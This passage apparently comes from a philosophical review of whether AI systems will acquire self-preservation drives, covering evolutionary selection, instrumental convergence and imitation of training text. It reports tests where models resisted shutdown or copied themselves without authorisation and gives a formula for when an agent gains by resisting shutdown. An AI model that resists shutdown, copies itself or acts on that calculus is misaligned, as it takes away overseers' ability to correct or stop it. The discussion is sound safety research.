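Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or at least kept them from breeding, and many breeds are obedient as a result. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference is decisive for predicting whether AI systems will be selfish.

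In one sense of the word, a population is domesticated if people control its reproduction. Today's AI systems are domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop and release. That doesn't make them safe, since people have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

Boudry and Friederich also use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, from his 2009 book. Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree and places processes on several scales, such as how faithfully offspring resemble their parents and how far success depends on an individual's own traits instead of luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves without varying. AI development is also far from the standard case, because companies borrow one another's ideas, which tangles the lines of descent, and engineers make large changes that they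 have reason to think will work.

However, a less Darwinian process is not necessarily slower or safer. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian selection among existing models from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. The AI researcher Luc Steels finds the speed this inheritance makes possible "deeply alarming", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary. The most important scale for survival drives is how far intelligent agents direct the selection, which Boudry and Friederich emphasise.

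Even under domestication, people can control every copy and still select for something they never intended, which Darwin called unconscious selection. Suppose some companion chatbots plead with users not to delete them, and users who hear this keep paying. A company that keeps the versions with the most subscribers will end up with chatbots that plead. Boudry would say that any harm still comes from human aims such as profit. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but a domesticated system could still come to resist deletion.

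Boudry and Friederich's examples from other industries have a similar limit. Competition has helped make flying safer because passengers care about safety and airlines suffer when they neglect it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, for instance, exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. But a firm might never notice that its AI sales agent has become slightly harder to pause, since that change is much less obvious than a plane crash.

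### Breeders and ecosystems

In 2026 Steels and two evolutionary biologists, Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry, took up the question in *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without that control.

Boudry discusses Müller and colleagues' examples in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Tierra was an ecosystem of small computer programs that copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved among them. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think techniques like this are getting closer to an ecosystem. Boudry replies that the system is a breeding programme,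 because the agents reproduce according to their scores on coding tests that people chose. That seems right, since evading its owners would help an agent reproduce only if it raised the agent's score.

Müller and colleagues have a stronger objection to the comparison with domestic animals. Farmers bred animals for their coats or milk, which hardly affects how easy they are to control. Developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and superior cognitive ability is what lets people control animals. Boudry answers that chess programs now far surpass grandmasters and are no harder to control. But skill at chess doesn't help a system evade human control, whereas skill at writing software or persuading people might. Müller and colleagues' objection shows that a survival drive would be more dangerous in a more capable system, but not that greater capability would produce one.

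In *Reply to Boudry*, which responds to Boudry's commentary on the paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a failure happens once in a million runs, a test of 10,000 runs will miss it 99 per cent of the time, yet a billion runs will produce about a thousand failures. Boudry points out that breeders worked from outward traits for thousands of years, but Boudry and Friederich mention that some of the potatoes they bred turned out to be poisonous.

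The two sides agree that if AI systems began to reproduce without human control, selection would favour whatever helped them survive, including the ability to evade removal, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry thinks some systems probably will escape eventually, but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller and colleagues are more worried, and cite tests in which AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation, though they say this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution.

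### A reason to stay in operation

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the best-known argument that AI systems will preserve themselves. An agent whose final goal extends some way into the future can often make success more likely if it is still around to act later, so it has a reason to stay around even if it places no value on its own survival. This argument, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead," doesn't depend on evolution.

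Self-preservation is one case of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means. Other cases are acquiring resources and preventing changes to one's goals. Bostrom thinks preserving its goals may matter more to a software agent than survival, because a copy with the same goals could carry on its work.

How strong the reason is depends on the situation. Let p be the agent's chance of reaching its goal if it stays on and q the chance that the goal comes about if someone shuts it down. Let r be the chance that resisting would work, and c the cost of trying, counted as a loss in the chance of success. The agent gains by resisting if

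r(p − q) − c > 0

Suppose a robot has a 90 per cent chance of delivering the coffee if it stays on, and a 10 per cent chance that somebody else will bring it if the robot is switched off. If an attempt to resist has a 50 per cent chance of success, it raises the chance of coffee by 0.5 × 80, or 40 percentage points. But if resisting would also alarm the owner enough to lower that chance by 50 points, the robot should let itself be switched off. If a second robot that is just as likely to deliver the coffee would take over, the first gains nothing by resisting.

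Drexler objects that the argument applies only to intelligent systems that act on final goals. This is correct, and Bostrom states the condition himself. But a system can meet this condition without having a permanent goal. An agent that spends six hours writing a program has a reason to keep running for those six hours, even if it has no goals for what happens afterwards.

Boudry thinks developers can remove a system's reason to preserve itself by making every goal conditional, so that the system pursues it only while running and always subject to further instructions. A robot that wants to fetch coffee unless its owner says stop has no reason to resist the owner. But it is difficult to train a system to have that goal. If nobody ever interrupts the training runs, an agent that learns "finish the job" earns the same reward as one that learns "finish the job unless someone says stop", just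 as running to the end of the course earned as much as getting the coin in Langosco's game. Developers can include interruptions in training. Boudry also suggests reducing the reward to zero for any resistance, but this works only on resistance that developers detect.

Philosophers have also questioned how much follows from the general thesis. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow uses decision theory to ask what an agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. Such an agent is biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and making choices that leave it more options later. Gallow finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list and concludes that the results only weakly support Bostrom's fears of catastrophe.

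The bias towards keeping options open can give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and the agent is equally likely to prefer any of them. Shutdown leads to one, while staying on lets the agent choose among the other three. There is then a three in four chance that the agent's preferred outcome requires staying on. But developers don't pick goals at random, and they have strong reason to favour goals compatible with an off switch.

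Thorstad (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026) argues that the case for expecting an AI takeover needs a strong form of the instrumental convergence thesis, which none of the leading defences establishes. An agent could have some reason to avoid being switched off without having a reason to take power from humanity. Thorstad's criticism therefore weakens predictions of catastrophe more than it weakens the modest prediction that an agent will sometimes resist shutdown.

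*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that agents have an instrumental reason to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal hasn't failed to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. A robot that is switched off has no goals either, but this doesn't mean it had no reason to stay on. A woman who wants to see her daughter graduate has a good reason to take her heart pills, even though she wouldn't be there to be disappointed if she died.

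Some defenders claim that most plans that would achieve a very hard goal are dangerous, whoever makes them. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* accepts that reality determines which results are possible, but holds that predictions about AI systems must also draw on how they think. This is a good point about language models, because a model that has learned from human text doesn't choose at random among all the plans that would work. If someone asks it to organise a wedding, it will suggest the kind of plan that people make.

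*Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, a blog post from October (Arepo, 2026), goes further, arguing that the thesis belongs to a class of predictions that were made before there was evidence and have mostly failed. The post adds that the thesis may be too vaguely defined to have predicted anything, and that on the best reading it describes AI behaviour poorly. The complaint about vagueness is fair when people say only that "almost any" intelligent system will seek "power". It is less fair to the argument about shutdown, which makes the testable prediction that an agent resisting shutdown to finish its job should stop resisting once the job is finished.

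### Survival at second hand

A language model could also get self-preserving behaviour from its training text. Selection gave people a fear of death, people wrote about it, and models learned to predict what they wrote. Drexler calls this the mimicry channel. Sheep still run from danger after thousands of years on farms because they inherited the behaviour from their wild ancestors. Human text may play a similar part for AI systems, which have no such ancestors.

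Training text includes examples of both resistance and compliance. In thrillers people fight for their lives, and in science fiction computers such as HAL 9000 kill to avoid disconnection. But in ordinary office correspondence, someone whose manager cancels a project usually stops working on it. A model that copies what people do should therefore resist in some settings and comply in others. Boudry, following Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, likewise treats such behaviour as role-play.

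Drexler thinks copied patterns, because they depend on context, are easier to change than foundational drives, but Boudry doubts that later training can completely remove the habits models pick up from human text. Both still regard self-preserving behaviour as a real risk.

Copying could be more dangerous than careful reasoning in one respect. Taylor (2026) argues in *Misguided power-seeking* that a model could tend to seek power because of its character and its reinforcement learning, rather than because it has worked out that power would be useful. If the model were very good at hacking but bad at judging whole plans, it might carry out dangerous steps in a plan that had no chance of success. Similarly, an agent copying a frightened character might try to preserve itself even when careful reasoning would show that resistance was pointless.

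### Telling the explanations apart

In tests, some models have acted to avoid being shut down, even when explicitly instructed not to. There are three possible explanations: selection or training gave the model a lasting drive to preserve itself, the model was protecting a goal it was working towards, or it was copying how people and fictional machines behave. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by changing one feature of a test at a time.

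| Change to the test | Lasting drive | Protecting a goal | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job is already finished | Still resists | Stops resisting | Depends on the story |
| Another system will finish the job equally well | Still resists | Stops resisting | Depends on the story |
| The prompt describes the shutdown in dull technical terms | Still resists | Still resists if the job is unfinished | Resists less |
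| The model plays a character who accepts death calmly | Still resists | Still resists if the job is unfinished | Resists less |

The explanations also lead to different predictions. If a drive for self-preservation comes from selection, it should grow stronger where systems copy themselves and weaker where developers keep only compliant ones. If systems resist shutdown to protect their goals, resistance should become more common as agents take on longer tasks and understand their situation better, unless training teaches them to stop on request. If systems imitate self-preservation from their training text, the behavior should depend on what that text contains and on which character later training selects.

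When a reader raised such tests in Human Progress' newsletter, Boudry replied that models that resist shutdown in one set-up comply in another, depending on the wording and on which instructions take priority. This inconsistency is good evidence against a lasting drive for self-preservation. Boudry takes it as a sign of role-play, but the models may still be protecting a goal, because they also learn from the wording what their task is and whether a shutdown would prevent them from completing it. Boudry's reply describes the model as trying to complete its task, which is close to Bostrom's explanation, at least while the task lasts.

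More than one explanation may be true of the same model. A model might first resist an interruption because characters in its training text would, and so finish its task. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen the resistance because the task was completed. After enough training, the resistance might no longer depend on imitating those characters, and a researcher who changed only the wording of the prompt would mistake it for a drive that had been there from the start.
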